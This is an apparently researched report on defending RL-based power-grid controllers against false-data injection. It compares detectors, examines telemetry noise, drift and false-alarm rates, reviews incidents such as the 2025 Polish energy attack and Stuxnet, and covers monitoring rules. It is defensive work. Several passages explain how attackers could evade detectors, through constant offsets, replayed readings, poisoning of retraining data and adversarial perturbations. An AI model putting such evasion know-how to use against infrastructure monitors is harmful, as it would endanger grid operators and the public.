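When an attacker kept changing the same bus, the offline detector was more accurate for all but one bus than the RL detector trained from scratch. Training against an adaptive attacker can therefore leave a detector vulnerable to simpler attacks. The RL detector that started from the offline one was at least about as accurate as the offline detector. Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly report no separate false-alarm rate, so the accuracy figures do not show how often normal operation would trigger an alarm.

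In a more recent comparison, an RL detector did worse than a digital twin. Sadi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Snitch Digital Twin-Based Anomaly Detection*, simulated wind generators at four points on a 39-bus grid. The attacks changed the converters' reactive-power settings, suddenly or gradually, or delayed their feedback by 20 milliseconds. Each converter had a digital twin that predicted its output, and the difference from the measured output, *r*, determined a trust score:

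trust = exp(−average of *r*²/σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of *r* in normal operation, so *r*²/σ² averages about 1 and a healthy converter scores around 0.37, not 1. If the differences were typically twice their normal size, the score would fall to about 0.02. The twins share their scores to help identify attacks on several generators at once.

The digital twin detected attacks after 100 simulation steps, compared with 400 for the RL detector and 600 for a supervised neural network. Sadi and colleagues report that the digital twin had 95% accuracy, had a 10% false-alarm rate and missed 8% of attacks. These figures cannot all come from the same test, because a detector that correctly classifies 90% of normal cases and 92% of attacks must have an overall accuracy between 90% and 92%.

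The digital twin might also perform worse on real equipment. In a simulation, the twin and the converter can follow nearly the same equations, but a real converter ages and differs from its model.

### Shuffling the sensor labels

The detectors described so far depend on evidence appearing in the data. *Moving-target defence* instead changes something the attacker needs to know, so false data prepared for the old arrangement no longer fits. In *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026), the moving target is the label that shows which PMU each reading came from. The sensors stay in place, but a device that gathers PMU data shuffles some of the labels before sending the readings on, and the control centre restores them.

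In the three-sensor example, adding 0.20 to sensors 1 and 3 leaves the residual test statistic *J* unchanged. If shuffling moves those changes to sensors 2 and 3, they add 533 to *J*, above the threshold of 6.63. But if it moves them to sensors 1 and 2, both angles appear to rise together and the test still does not detect the changes. Shuffling therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that the test will detect a consistent injection.

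Every three seconds, an RL agent decides how many labels to shuffle, which ones, and how the control centre will restore them. Restoring them with a shared secret key takes under 2 milliseconds on a 14-bus grid. Matching each reading to a predicted value takes about 90 milliseconds but still works if someone steals the key. If the key is stolen, shuffling can be worse than doing nothing. On the 14-bus grid, the share of false readings that reached their target undetected rose from 31% without shuffling to 46% when the defender shuffled 20% of the labels and the attacker had the key.

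The next table gives results for the main version of the agent. Detection is the share of altered sensors that the control centre's bad-data check flagged. Estimation error is the relative error in the readings the attacker had targeted. The adaptive attacker was another RL agent. It could see what share of the labels the defender had last shuffled, but not their new arrangement.

| Grid | Detection, prepared attacks | Detection, adaptive attacker | Error, prepared attacks | Error, adaptive attacker |
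|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 93.2% | 92.5% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57-bus | 93.6% | 93.8% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118-bus | 93.4% | 92.1% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

The detection rate barely changed against the adaptive attacker, but the errors in the restored data grew by a factor of about two to four. A controller that used this data could therefore receive much worse readings.

Shuffling also accounted for only part of that rate. Without it, the check on the 14-bus grid flagged 69% of altered sensors, although the attacks were meant to pass. Haider, Mali and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often mistakes in restoring the labels would make normal readings look false.

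They also tested the agent on real-time hardware with 18 virtual PMUs and one physical PMU. The detection rate reached 83.2% by the end of the session. After each reshuffle, the new arrangement took an average of 2.6% of the three-second cycle to take effect.

### Adding a known signal

The virtual-power-plant defence described earlier changes some units' power output slightly and looks for the effect in voltage measurements. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* models each change in voltage as

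Δ*V* = *x*_P Δ*P* + *x*_Q Δ*Q* + *e*

where Δ*P* and Δ*Q* are the secret changes in active and reactive power, and *e* is noise from loads and meters. The operator estimates *x*_P and *x*_Q from earlier probes, so the method needs no map of the feeder. The detector multiplies each observed voltage change by the expected one and adds up the products. If the probe's trace is missing, the sum should be close to zero, and the detector treats this as a sign of an attack.

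Smaller probes disturb the grid less, but their traces take longer to confirm. Suppose each expected change is 0.0005 per unit and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. Over 64 samples, the average sums with and without the trace differ by four standard deviations of the sum, and a threshold halfway between them gives an error rate of 2.3% in each direction. With probes half as large, the error rate would be 16%, and the operator would need four times as many samples to bring it back to 2.3%.

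In the paper, an RL agent learned to make the probes ten times smaller without affecting detection. The simulations used 13-bus and 123-bus feeders, with attacks that altered voltage readings, changed power settings or blocked data. However, the false-alarm rate that the operator sets is the chance of finding the trace during an attack, which would normally count as a missed attack, so setting it to 1% does not limit false alarms in normal operation to 1%.

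The equations also suggest that a constant offset in the voltage readings could evade this detector, as it could PEDM, because it would leave the trace intact. Replaying old readings should remove the trace, but the paper did not test replay, coordinated attacks on several units, or attackers who try to preserve the trace.

### Using these monitors with an RL controller

A utility could use most of these monitors to screen an RL controller's inputs, but how well they would work has to be inferred. The attacks in these studies were designed to mislead state estimation, disturb the grid or evade a detector. None was an adversarial perturbation computed to change a policy's action.

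The traffic monitor may carry over most directly to learned controllers, because blocked or replayed messages look the same whatever the attacker intends. But it caught only 11% of attacks that changed values, as a perturbation does. The pattern detector could help if the perturbation didn't match how voltages normally move together, but it would be less useful against very small changes. On the 14-bus grid, it caught only half of the attacks that shifted an angle by a constant 0.1°.

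Shuffling labels could weaken a perturbation even when the alarm does not go off. The attacker computes a specific change for each input, and shuffling would apply some of those changes to the wrong inputs. The perturbation might then act more like random noise, which did much less harm than computed perturbations in the CityLearn experiments. This would work only if the attacker altered the data before the control centre restored the labels.

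Detectors that learn normal behaviour would need new training data. An RL controller may charge batteries or move taps at different times from the conventional controller it replaces, which would change the normal voltage pattern and could cause false alarms. The same could happen each time the utility retrained the policy.

Probing could interfere with the controller. If two tap positions have nearly equal scores, a small voltage change from a probe might switch the controller from one to the other. The tap change would then alter the voltages and could hide the trace used for detection. On a feeder whose controller acts once an hour, the operator could probe between actions and stop before the controller's next reading. A controller that acts every few seconds would leave no such gap, so its designers would probably need to include the probes in its training.

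## Noise, drift and false alarms in real telemetry

Simulations of grid attacks often add independent Gaussian noise of 1% or 2% to every reading and deliver them all on time. Real telemetry also has occasional large errors, errors that affect groups of meters together, lost packets and inaccurate clocks. Any of these can cause a false alarm. The field data below come from ordinary grid monitoring, mostly PMUs, and none from a grid with an RL controller. A feeder controller would probably rely more on SCADA, for which there are fewer published measurements of this kind.

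### The size and shape of measurement errors

The PMU standard limits the combined error in magnitude and angle to 1% in steady conditions. *On the Variability of Random Errors Distribution in PMUs* (Castello, Muscas and colleagues, 2025) reports maximum voltage errors of 0.12% to 0.22% for three commercial PMUs of the same model fed with laboratory signals. The noise in most simulations is therefore larger than a good PMU's error. However, the test left out the instrument transformers, which reduce the grid's voltage and current to levels a PMU can measure and add errors of their own.

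Field errors do not follow the Gaussian curve that simulations assume. In *Assessing Gaussian Assumption of PMU Measurement Error Using Field Data*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) compared readings from places on the western US grid where two PMUs should give the same value. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the true value and leaves the difference between the two errors, which would be Gaussian if both errors were. None of the nine sets of duplicate measurements they checked had Gaussian differences. All had long tails, meaning that large errors were more common than a Gaussian curve predicts.

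Long-tailed errors cause more false alarms because alarm thresholds lie in the tail. With Gaussian errors, 0.27% of readings are more than three standard deviations from the average. With Laplace errors, one of the long-tailed types that Wang and colleagues suggest, the share is 1.4%. On a PMU that sends 30 samples a second, a three-standard-deviation limit would produce about 7,000 false alarms a day with Gaussian errors and 37,000 with Laplace errors. Raising the limit to 4.2 standard deviations would cut the Laplace figure to about 7,000, but an attacker could then make larger changes unnoticed.

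*Power Distribution System Synchrophasors with Non-Gaussian Errors* (Huang, Thimmisetty and colleagues, 2018) used the same subtraction method on distribution networks. Gaussian errors would fail its normality test 5% of the time. Voltage magnitudes from one pair of sensors failed it in 74.5% of one-second windows and 99.5% of ten-second windows. But a failure does not show that the departure from normality is large, because longer windows contain more samples, which lets the test detect smaller departures.

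Castello and colleagues found that magnitude errors in the laboratory passed the same test at every sample size, while angle errors from two of the three devices passed with 100 samples but failed with 3,000. They warn that field data mix an instrument's own errors with outside effects. A detector has to work with that mixture, so field results are a better guide than laboratory results for setting its threshold.

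Errors shared between meters can harm detection more than long-tailed noise does. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) tested both in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, using a simulated 14-bus grid and their two-sided residual test, which flags readings that fit the grid model either too poorly or too well. With independent long-tailed noise, the F1 score stayed between 0.95 and 0.97, about the same as with Gaussian noise. The score fell to 0.64 when the noise on different meters had a correlation of 0.5. If half the test cases were attacks and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, a score of 0.64 means the test caught only about half of the attacks. Real meters could have correlated errors if they share a clock or an instrument transformer.

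Changing the amount of Gaussian noise from 0.5% to 3% barely affected the score, because these attacks are detectable by having too little noise. But more noise helps an attacker who changes a reading by a fixed amount. In the three-sensor example, adding 0.05 to sensor 1 triggers an alarm 62% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the noise doubles and the threshold still gives a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of an alarm falls to 13%.

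### Clocks and polling times

A PMU measures voltage angles against a clock, usually set by GPS. At 60 Hz the angle turns through 21,600 degrees a second, so a clock error of 26.4 microseconds shifts it by 0.57 degrees. Huang, Li and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Data quality issues for synchrophasor applications Part I* that this shift alone uses up the 1% error limit. An error of 4.6 microseconds shifts the angle by 0.1 degrees, the size of constant falsification that the pattern detector on the 14-bus grid missed half the time. A more sensitive detector would therefore also respond to small clock errors.

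Huang, Li and colleagues found that PMUs lost their GPS signal about five times a day between 2009 and 2012, for an average of 6.7 seconds. A PMU's internal clock keeps running without the signal, and under the 2011 standard it still qualifies for the best timing grade if the loss has lasted less than ten seconds. Most of these losses are probably harmless, but a monitor that raised an alarm for each one would produce about 500 alarms a day on a network with 100 PMUs. Longer losses are more serious. *Smart Grid State Estimation with PMUs Time Synchronization Errors* (2019) shows that clock errors can easily spoil a state estimate that does not account for them, even on a grid with many PMUs.

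SCADA has a different timing problem, because it reads its sensors at slightly different moments. Suppose that in the three-sensor example the first angle rises from 0.10 to 0.15 between the polls of sensor 1 and sensor 3, while the second angle stays at 0.05. Sensors 1 and 3 both report 0.10, but the estimator predicts 0.05 for sensor 3. The discrepancy of 0.05 exceeds the alarm limit of 0.045, even though every sensor was correct when SCADA read it.

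Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Test for Non-Synchronized Errors of State Estimation Using Real Data*, measured the state estimation error caused by non-synchronized data on part of the North American grid and found that it rose rapidly when the grid oscillated. False alarms would therefore be most likely during a disturbance, when operators have the least time to check them.

### Missing, stuck and misplaced data

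In *Using Synchrophasor Status Word as Data Quality Indicator*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2022) examined two years of recordings from 188 PMUs on the eastern US grid. Most were missing 5% to 20% of their key measurements. Eighteen reported a frequency of exactly 60 Hz, four constantly and the rest intermittently, probably because they were misconfigured. In July 2016, 57 PMUs appeared to have voltage values in place of current or frequency values.

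The archive also held duplicates of an hour of data from 79 PMUs, possibly because of a mistake in storing or packaging the data. The duplicates may never have appeared in a control room, but a detector trained on the archive would still learn from them.

Much of the data loss between a sensor and a control centre is brief. Huang, Li and colleagues collected four weeks of data from frequency recorders that plug into ordinary wall outlets and send ten packets a second over the public internet. About 95% of the losses involved one to three packets in a row, or at most 0.3 seconds. Delays varied greatly even within a minute. Hu and Cheng (2023) point out in *Synchrophasor System Data Quality* that delayed packets can also be lost, because the device that combines data from several PMUs may discard them if they arrive too late.

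Missing readings weaken any check that depends on surplus readings. The 14-bus grid in Liu and colleagues' test had 68 readings for 27 unknowns, which left 41 surplus. If a fifth of the readings were missing, about 27 surplus would remain. A perturbation chosen without regard to the grid equations would then add about a third less to the residual statistic.

Each PMU sample carries a *status word*, 16 bits meant to flag errors and lost timing. In Cheng and colleagues' data, it indicated no problem for 99.76% of the physically unreasonable values. Even when all the key measurements were missing, it indicated no problem 51% of the time. *A multi criteria method for continuous PMU data quality evaluation* (2026), based on experience with the Brazilian grid, also warns that filtering by these bits alone lets some outliers through. A detector therefore needs its own checks for bad data.

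### Faults that resemble attacks

Many of these faults look like the attacks described earlier. *Transmission Line Parameter Estimation Under Non-Gaussian Measurement Noise* (2022) lists data tampering among the sources of PMU noise, alongside ageing transformers and clock errors. The table lists evidence that could help distinguish faults from attacks.

| Ordinary cause | Attack it resembles | Evidence that could help |
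|---|---|---|
| Late or duplicated packet | Replay | Time stamps, and delays at other sensors on the same link |
| Miscalibrated sensor | Constant false offset | Maintenance records, or a second instrument |
| Sensor stuck at one value | Repeated old reading | Whether nearby sensors still vary |
| PMU clock error | False voltage angle | Whether all of that PMU's angles shift together |
| Cloud front | Sudden false drop in solar output | Power entering the feeder at the substation |
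| Wrong switch position on record | False power flow | An independent report of the switch position |

Suppose a 2 MW solar site suddenly reports 0.5 MW while loads and batteries stay the same. If a cloud has cut the site's output, the substation must supply about 1.5 MW more. If the report is false, the substation's supply does not change. This check depends on a substation meter that the attacker cannot alter. Without one, a detector could compare the report with those from nearby solar sites, but a small cloud might cover only the site in question.

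Wrong topology records can produce very large residuals. Suppose the line in the three-sensor example is open but the control centre's records show it as closed. If the angles are 0.20 and 0.05, sensor 3 correctly reports zero flow while the estimator's model predicts 0.15. The test statistic is then 75, far above the threshold of 6.63. A false reading of zero on a closed line would give the same result.

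Stuck sensors are a particular problem for tests that flag data for being too regular. A simple check for frequencies that never change would have flagged 18 of the 188 PMUs in the eastern US (nearly 10%), even though a constant reading doesn't necessarily mean that a PMU is under attack.

### Drift and retraining

A detector can also become less accurate because the grid changes. Suppose 20 households on the example feeder buy electric cars and charge them at 7 kW each at the same time every evening, adding 0.14 MW of load. If each added megawatt lowers the voltage at a bus by 0.04 per unit, the voltage there falls by 0.0056 per unit.

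That drop would be harmless on most evenings, but it could cause many false alarms in a detector that had learned the old pattern. If the detector's prediction errors had a standard deviation of 0.002, the new cars would shift them by 2.8 standard deviations. If the detector flagged voltages more than three standard deviations below its prediction, its false alarm rate would rise from 0.13% of readings to 42% during the charging period.

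New solar panels would raise midday voltages. Seasons change both load and solar output, and switching customers from one feeder to another can change many voltages at once. An RL controller's training data may also become outdated, so an uncertainty alarm could correctly indicate unfamiliar conditions when there is no attack.

Researchers call such changes *concept drift*. *A Stream Learning Approach for Real-Time Identification of False Data Injection Attacks* (2022) notes that learned detectors usually either assume that conditions stay the same or need a lot of computing power to keep updating. In the two-sided test study, Liu and colleagues tested detectors after the simulated 14-bus grid changed its line connections. A detector that used the measurements directly had an F1 score of 0.750 on its training layout and 0 on the other layouts. One that used all the individual residuals scored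 0.980 on its training layout and between 0.002 and 0.441 on the others.

A detector that used only the total residual statistic stayed above 0.99. The statistic's distribution under normal conditions depends on the number of surplus readings, which stayed the same when the lines changed. However, state estimation had the correct layout in every test, so the result does not show how the detector would perform with a wrong switch record.

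Utilities can deal with drift by retraining the detector on recent data, but slow tampering can then shift what the detector treats as normal. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) demonstrated this in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. Limiting the size of each update does not solve the problem, because twelve monthly shifts of half a standard deviation add up to six standard deviations in a year. Comparing new data with a fixed, trusted record would reveal the total shift, but that total would include legitimate changes from new cars and solar panels, which someone would have to separate from tampering.

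An unnoticed attack can also enter the training data by accident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data*, using data from a water-treatment testbed. They added attack data labelled as normal, equal to 1% to 10% of the original training set. The table shows some of their detectors and the largest drop for each in any contamination test.

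| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Principal components | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

For the neural network that processed sequences, 1% contamination was enough to cut the score from 0.881 to about 0.440. In a year of hourly readings, 1% is less than four days. The nearest-neighbours detector and the local outlier factor compare a new point with the training points closest to it, so a few mislabelled attacks can make similar attacks look normal. Principal components and isolation forest summarize the data more broadly, which made them more stable, but even with clean training data, principal components missed 31% of attacks and isolation forest missed 42%.

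The researchers set every alarm threshold with clean, correctly labelled data. A utility that missed an attack in its training data could easily miss it in the data used to set the threshold too. The researchers also trained and tested most of the detectors on shuffled readings, which can inflate the clean scores through data leakage.

### How many alarms are real

If the 5.8% FPR95 of Zhang's best uncertainty alarm is its daily false-alarm rate, the alarm would raise about 21 false alarms a year. Suppose that one day in 1,000 contains an attack and that the alarm catches 95% of attacks. Over 1,000 days, it would raise about 58 false alarms and an average of 0.95 real ones. About 1.6% of alarms would then be real, and staff would investigate about 61 false alarms for each attack they found.

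The next table shows the same calculation for lower false-alarm rates. It keeps the detection rate at 95%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally catches fewer attacks.

| False-alarm rate per day | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 21 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.6 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 49% |

If attacks occur on one day in 1,000, about half of all alarms would be false even with only one false alarm every three years. The false share would be higher if attacks were rarer. A utility would also find it hard to confirm that a detector was that good. Showing with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% per normal day takes about 3,000 normal days without a false alarm, or more than eight years, and the feeder would probably change a lot in that time.

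More frequent checks produce more false alarms. A SCADA system that polls every two seconds makes 43,200 scans a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per scan would produce about 43 false alarms a day, or one every 33 minutes. A detector whose false-alarm rate looks small in test results can therefore be unusable in a control room.

Switching unnecessarily to a good fallback controller 21 times a year may do little harm, but investigating 21 suspected intrusions would be a much greater burden. Hu and Cheng describe a similar burden with lost PMU data, where tracing a loss through several organizations takes a long time and losses too small to trigger an alarm may get little attention.

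### Waiting for several alarms

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several anomalous readings in a row. The detector that Kravchik and colleagues studied raised an alarm only if every residual in a window exceeded the threshold, which prevented false alarms caused by short spikes. If false anomalies were independent, requiring three in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms in the SCADA example from 43 a day to one every 63 years.

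In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, because a stuck sensor or passing cloud lasts for more than one scan. If each false alarm had a 90% chance of continuing on the next scan, the 43 alarms a day would come in about four clusters, and 81% of clusters would last at least three scans. The rule would then leave about 3.5 false alarms a day, only slightly fewer than if each cluster counted as one alarm.

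Waiting also delays the detection of real attacks, especially subtle ones. Assuming independent scans, an attack that exceeded the threshold on 95% of scans would take about seven seconds on average to do so three times in a row. If it exceeded the threshold on only 10% of scans, a single alarm would take 20 seconds on average, but three in a row would take 37 minutes. If the detector checked only the observations of an hourly controller, the controller would act on false data at least twice before the third score arrived. An attack that lasted for one observation would never trigger the rule.

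### Separate thresholds

Separate thresholds for each hour of the day and season would prevent false alarms about normal daily peaks, but a year of hourly readings provides only about 91 readings for each of the 96 thresholds. If the utility set each threshold at the highest score among its normal readings, the false-alarm rate would average about 1%, but by chance about one threshold in 20 would have a rate above 3.2%.

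Several years of data would make the thresholds more reliable, but older data would be less representative because of drift. A utility could instead use a model to predict each reading from the time, weather and load, then set one threshold for the prediction errors. That would make better use of the data if the errors varied by about the same amount at all hours.

### Combining evidence and diagnosing faults

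A monitor that checks both network traffic and physical measurements can raise an alarm when either check is positive or only when both are. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is about 2% when either check is enough and 0.01% when both are required. But requiring both would miss most attacks that leave evidence in only one place. Abnormal messages and inconsistent false readings were attacks of this kind in Hoque and colleagues' simulation.

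The two checks may also raise false alarms together. A communications fault could delay packets and leave the state estimator with old readings, which would set off both. The traffic data could still help explain the alarm, for example if every sensor on one link was late at the same time.

Another approach is to screen for known faults before looking for attacks. Follum and Amidan (2016), in *A data quality filter for PMU measurements*, developed an automatic filter for a tool that looks for anomalies in PMU data, because there is too much data to check by hand. Hu and Cheng suggest that every device that relays PMU data should record its own losses and pass the record on, which would make faults easier to locate. NASPI (2017), the North American group that promotes the use of PMUs, proposes testing each application many times on datasets with known errors. Testing an attack detector this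 way would show, before it goes into service, which faults cause false alarms.

Screening creates a security risk, because an attacker could make false data look like a common fault. A filter that simply discarded suspicious readings would then discard evidence of the attack. The controller should not rely on a doubtful reading, whether a fault or an attack caused it, so a safer design would stop using the reading immediately and diagnose the cause later.

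The controller cannot switch to its fallback every time a reading is missing. If it needs 20 sensors and each is independently unavailable 5% of the time, all 20 are available only 36% of the time, so the fallback would run the other 64%. The controller therefore has to work with some missing readings, for example by estimating them from nearby sensors, and the detector's threshold must allow for the uncertainty those estimates add.

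## Incidents and deployed systems

The harm from a missed attack depends on how much the controller can do without human approval. Published accounts from laboratories and grid operators describe RL controllers that run batteries in test houses and RL tools that advise control room staff. None of the accounts below describes an RL controller acting on its own on a public grid. The recorded attacks all involved conventional control systems.

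### Field trials

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) tested an RL controller on real equipment in four reproductions of houses. Each had a battery, solar panels and a device that imitated household demand and an electric car charger. A safety layer was meant to keep the controller's actions within limits. The other methods tested were simple rules, a decision tree and a program that planned ahead, and their costs were within 0.6% of each other. The RL controller, which was still learning during the trial, had costs 25.5% higher than theirs.

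Learning in service amounts to constant retraining, with the same risk of false alarms from a detector trained on the controller's earlier behaviour.

*HomeLabGym* (2024) reports a short experiment in which a controller ran a real home battery. The controller had finished training in a simulator, where it learned to profit from changes in the Belgian electricity price. Its daily reward on the real battery was 2% lower than in simulation. A detector based on the simulator's predictions would need them to match each reading to within 2%, and the small loss of reward does not show that they did.

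Both trials measured cost or reward, not resistance to tampering. The same is true of the research-factory deployment mentioned at the start.

### Advice to control rooms

On transmission grids, the most developed use of machine learning is to suggest which lines and substation connections to switch when part of the network is overloaded. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey of such tools by NESO, which operates Britain's transmission grid, found partly developed tools in operation at 13 transmission operators, but only "a handful" of operators were in the early stages of using machine learning for this. The tools remained in test environments or gave control rooms limited support, usually through a separate team that ran the simulations and advised control room staff.

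NESO also found that the tools were not integrated with SCADA or the energy management system, the main software in a control room, so an attacker who falsified live telemetry would have a less direct route to them. NESO lists vulnerability to data perturbations and fragility when the network changes among the drawbacks of machine learning for this task.

Several European projects keep a person between the recommendation and the switch:

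- **GridOptions.** The Dutch operator TenneT uses this tool to recommend switching actions for the next day or later the same day, as Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts it among the first AI-based tools in control rooms and notes that such tools only assist the operator. Neither identifies it as an RL system.
- **InnOpTEM.** This German project does include RL, as one of four approaches to relieving congestion on the transmission grid. According to *InnOpTEM*, the approaches serve mainly as decision support.
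- **AINETUS.** This open-source assistant from a European consortium includes RL agents that advise operators. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case in which the assistant alerts the operator when limitations in the data prevent full autonomy. Such an alert could help with missing readings, but false readings that are complete and consistent might not trigger it.

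Human approval protects against tampering only if the operator has other information. An operator who saw the same false voltage as the controller would probably approve the wrong tap change.

Simulated grids still leave out much of what operators face. *RL2Grid* (Donti, 2025) presents a simulation benchmark, developed with grid operators, that includes their safety constraints and some of their usual control rules. Existing RL methods struggled with it. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* describes the gap between simulated test cases and real grids as a significant open challenge.

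### Automatic control in Switzerland

The clearest case of AI acting on a live grid without prior approval is at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator. When generation and consumption differ from the schedule, Swissgrid pays power plants and other suppliers to make up the difference with what it calls control energy. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that Swissgrid introduced an automatic tool for this between January and May 2025. The tool predicts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators regularly check the results but do not approve each activation first.

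Swissgrid calls the tool AI but does not say that it uses RL, so the tool is not evidence that RL controllers run live grids. Swissgrid also does not mention a check for falsified inputs in its public descriptions of the tool.

The way the grid is organized may provide some protection. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the operator uses manually activated reserves first and saves its automatic reserves for critical situations, so it may have capacity left to correct a wrong activation. Neighbouring countries also meter the lines that cross the border. If false data hid a shortage in Switzerland, more power than scheduled would flow in, and the neighbours' meters would show it.

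### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. CERT Polska, a national team that handles computer security incidents, investigated. The table draws on its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) and its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, which covers the smaller heat and power plant.

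| Site | What the attackers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled remote terminal units and communication devices; at some sites, also wiped operator computers or disabled protective relays | Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but generation continued |
| Heat and power plant serving nearly 500,000 customers | Tried to destroy data on the plant's computers | Security software blocked the attack |
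| Heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents | Stopped industrial controllers and locked them with a password | A turbine and the water treatment system shut down briefly; customers kept their heat and electricity |

A remote terminal unit collects a substation's measurements and passes on the grid operator's commands, so disabling it cuts off both. CERT Polska classifies the effects as loss of view and loss of control under MITRE ATT&CK, which has a separate category for manipulated readings. Nothing in either report suggests that the attackers sent false data, but they erased many logs, so investigators could not reconstruct everything they did.

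A monitor could detect that 30 sites had stopped reporting without using statistics, but deciding how to respond would be harder. If the controller's software fills each gap with the last value it received, old readings that still look normal replace the lost ones. A droop rule that uses only local voltage could keep operating without the missing reports.

The attackers did not falsify data, but their access made this a realistic threat because they could replace the software on some of the units that report measurements to the grid operator. Writing software that sends believable false readings takes much more knowledge than breaking a unit. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) describes a group that has been collecting grid layouts and operating data from US utilities, the kind of information needed to inject consistent false readings. Dragos sells network monitoring products,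 so it has a commercial interest in describing the threat as serious.

The attack also casts doubt on the idea that an attacker can control only a few sensors. Many of the devices still had their default passwords, and CERT Polska notes that companies often reuse the same accounts at several sites. Al-Eryani proved how many false channels a monitor can tolerate, but an attacker could gain control of dozens of channels with one password.

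A separate communications link may not be independent either. The attackers reached the smaller heat plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the distribution operator used for its telemetry. CERT Polska found that networks configured this way were common in Poland, and recommends that plants treat them as untrusted. An intruder who compromised the main voltage sensor could also compromise a backup sensor on such a network.

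Network monitoring would have had the best chance of giving early warning. The attackers began scanning the smaller plant's network for devices and trying to log in to its firewall between 18 and 25 December. A detector that examined only measurements would probably have had nothing to find until the controllers stopped on 29 December.

Staff at that plant first blamed the shutdown on a contractor, because maintenance was under way. When they began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., the attackers were still in the network and stayed until about 10:10. To restart quickly, staff reset the controllers to factory settings, which deleted the logs. A fallback controller might likewise have to run while the intruder still has access, and a detector should store its evidence where a reset cannot erase it.

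### Replayed readings in Stuxnet

The best-known case of false readings concealing an attack on equipment occurred outside the grid. Stuxnet, malware discovered by researchers in 2010, targeted the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Ralph Langner's 2013 analysis, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes a version that closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack, so that both the plant's control program and the operators' screens received the recording instead of the real readings. How much damage this version caused is unknown.

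The attack combined a replay with command tampering, and the controller was a conventional program with fixed rules. Because the malware ran inside the industrial controller, messages between it and the control room could look normal, so a network monitor on that link would have had little to detect. A pressure gauge connected to a separate system could have revealed the attack.

A 21-second loop of replayed readings would be easier to notice on a distribution feeder than on centrifuges, which run under nearly constant conditions for long periods. Load on a feeder rises and falls, and 21 seconds covers only about 5 to 10 SCADA polls, so voltages that repeated the same few values through the evening peak would look wrong within hours. An attacker could instead replay readings from the same time on an earlier day, which would be much harder to recognize.

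### Attacks on learned grid controllers

No publicly known attack appears to have used adversarial perturbations against a learned controller on a real grid. Simple methods were enough for attackers to damage devices in Poland and to open circuit breakers in the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

This absence is weak evidence that such attacks are unlikely, because there have been so few targets. If 20 RL controllers had each run for a year without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 14% per controller per year, at 95% confidence. This also assumes that someone would have noticed every attack. A successful perturbation would leave plausible readings and legal commands, and an operator might blame the poor results on bad training, much as staff at the Polish heat plant at first misread something far more obvious.

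The record suggests giving priority to lost telemetry and deliberate equipment shutdowns, which an RL controller would currently be more likely to face than carefully computed false readings. That could change if such controllers became common and utilities closed off the easier routes of attack.

### Rules on monitoring

The relevant US rule is *CIP-015-1*, a reliability standard that requires grid companies to collect data on activity inside their control networks, detect anomalies in it and evaluate what they find. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes such standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC approved this one in June 2025 and ordered NERC to extend it, according to NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision*. FERC approved the extended version, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026.

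Neither version is enforceable yet. Dragos gives these dates for the companies that FERC regulates:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| October 2028 | CIP-015-1, at control centres |
| October 2029 | CIP-015-2 replaces it and adds systems that control electronic or physical access to control centres |
| October 2030 | Monitoring extends to the remaining medium-impact systems, such as those at substations |
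| October 2031 | Monitoring extends to the access systems at those sites |

CIP-015-1 does not require companies to check measurement values or a controller's inputs. A company can comply by comparing traffic with a record of normal communication. Hoque and colleagues' test on real grid traffic showed that a monitor of this kind can miss most attacks that change values.

The standard also leaves out many places where an attacker could alter the data. It exempts communication links between separate protected networks, which can include the link from a substation to a control centre. It also exempts most distribution equipment, apart from certain systems such as large automatic load-shedding schemes, so it would not normally cover the voltage controller on the example feeder.

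The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an input check. It classifies AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, and the duties for these systems now apply from December 2027. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err, including adversarial perturbations. Other articles require event logs and human oversight.

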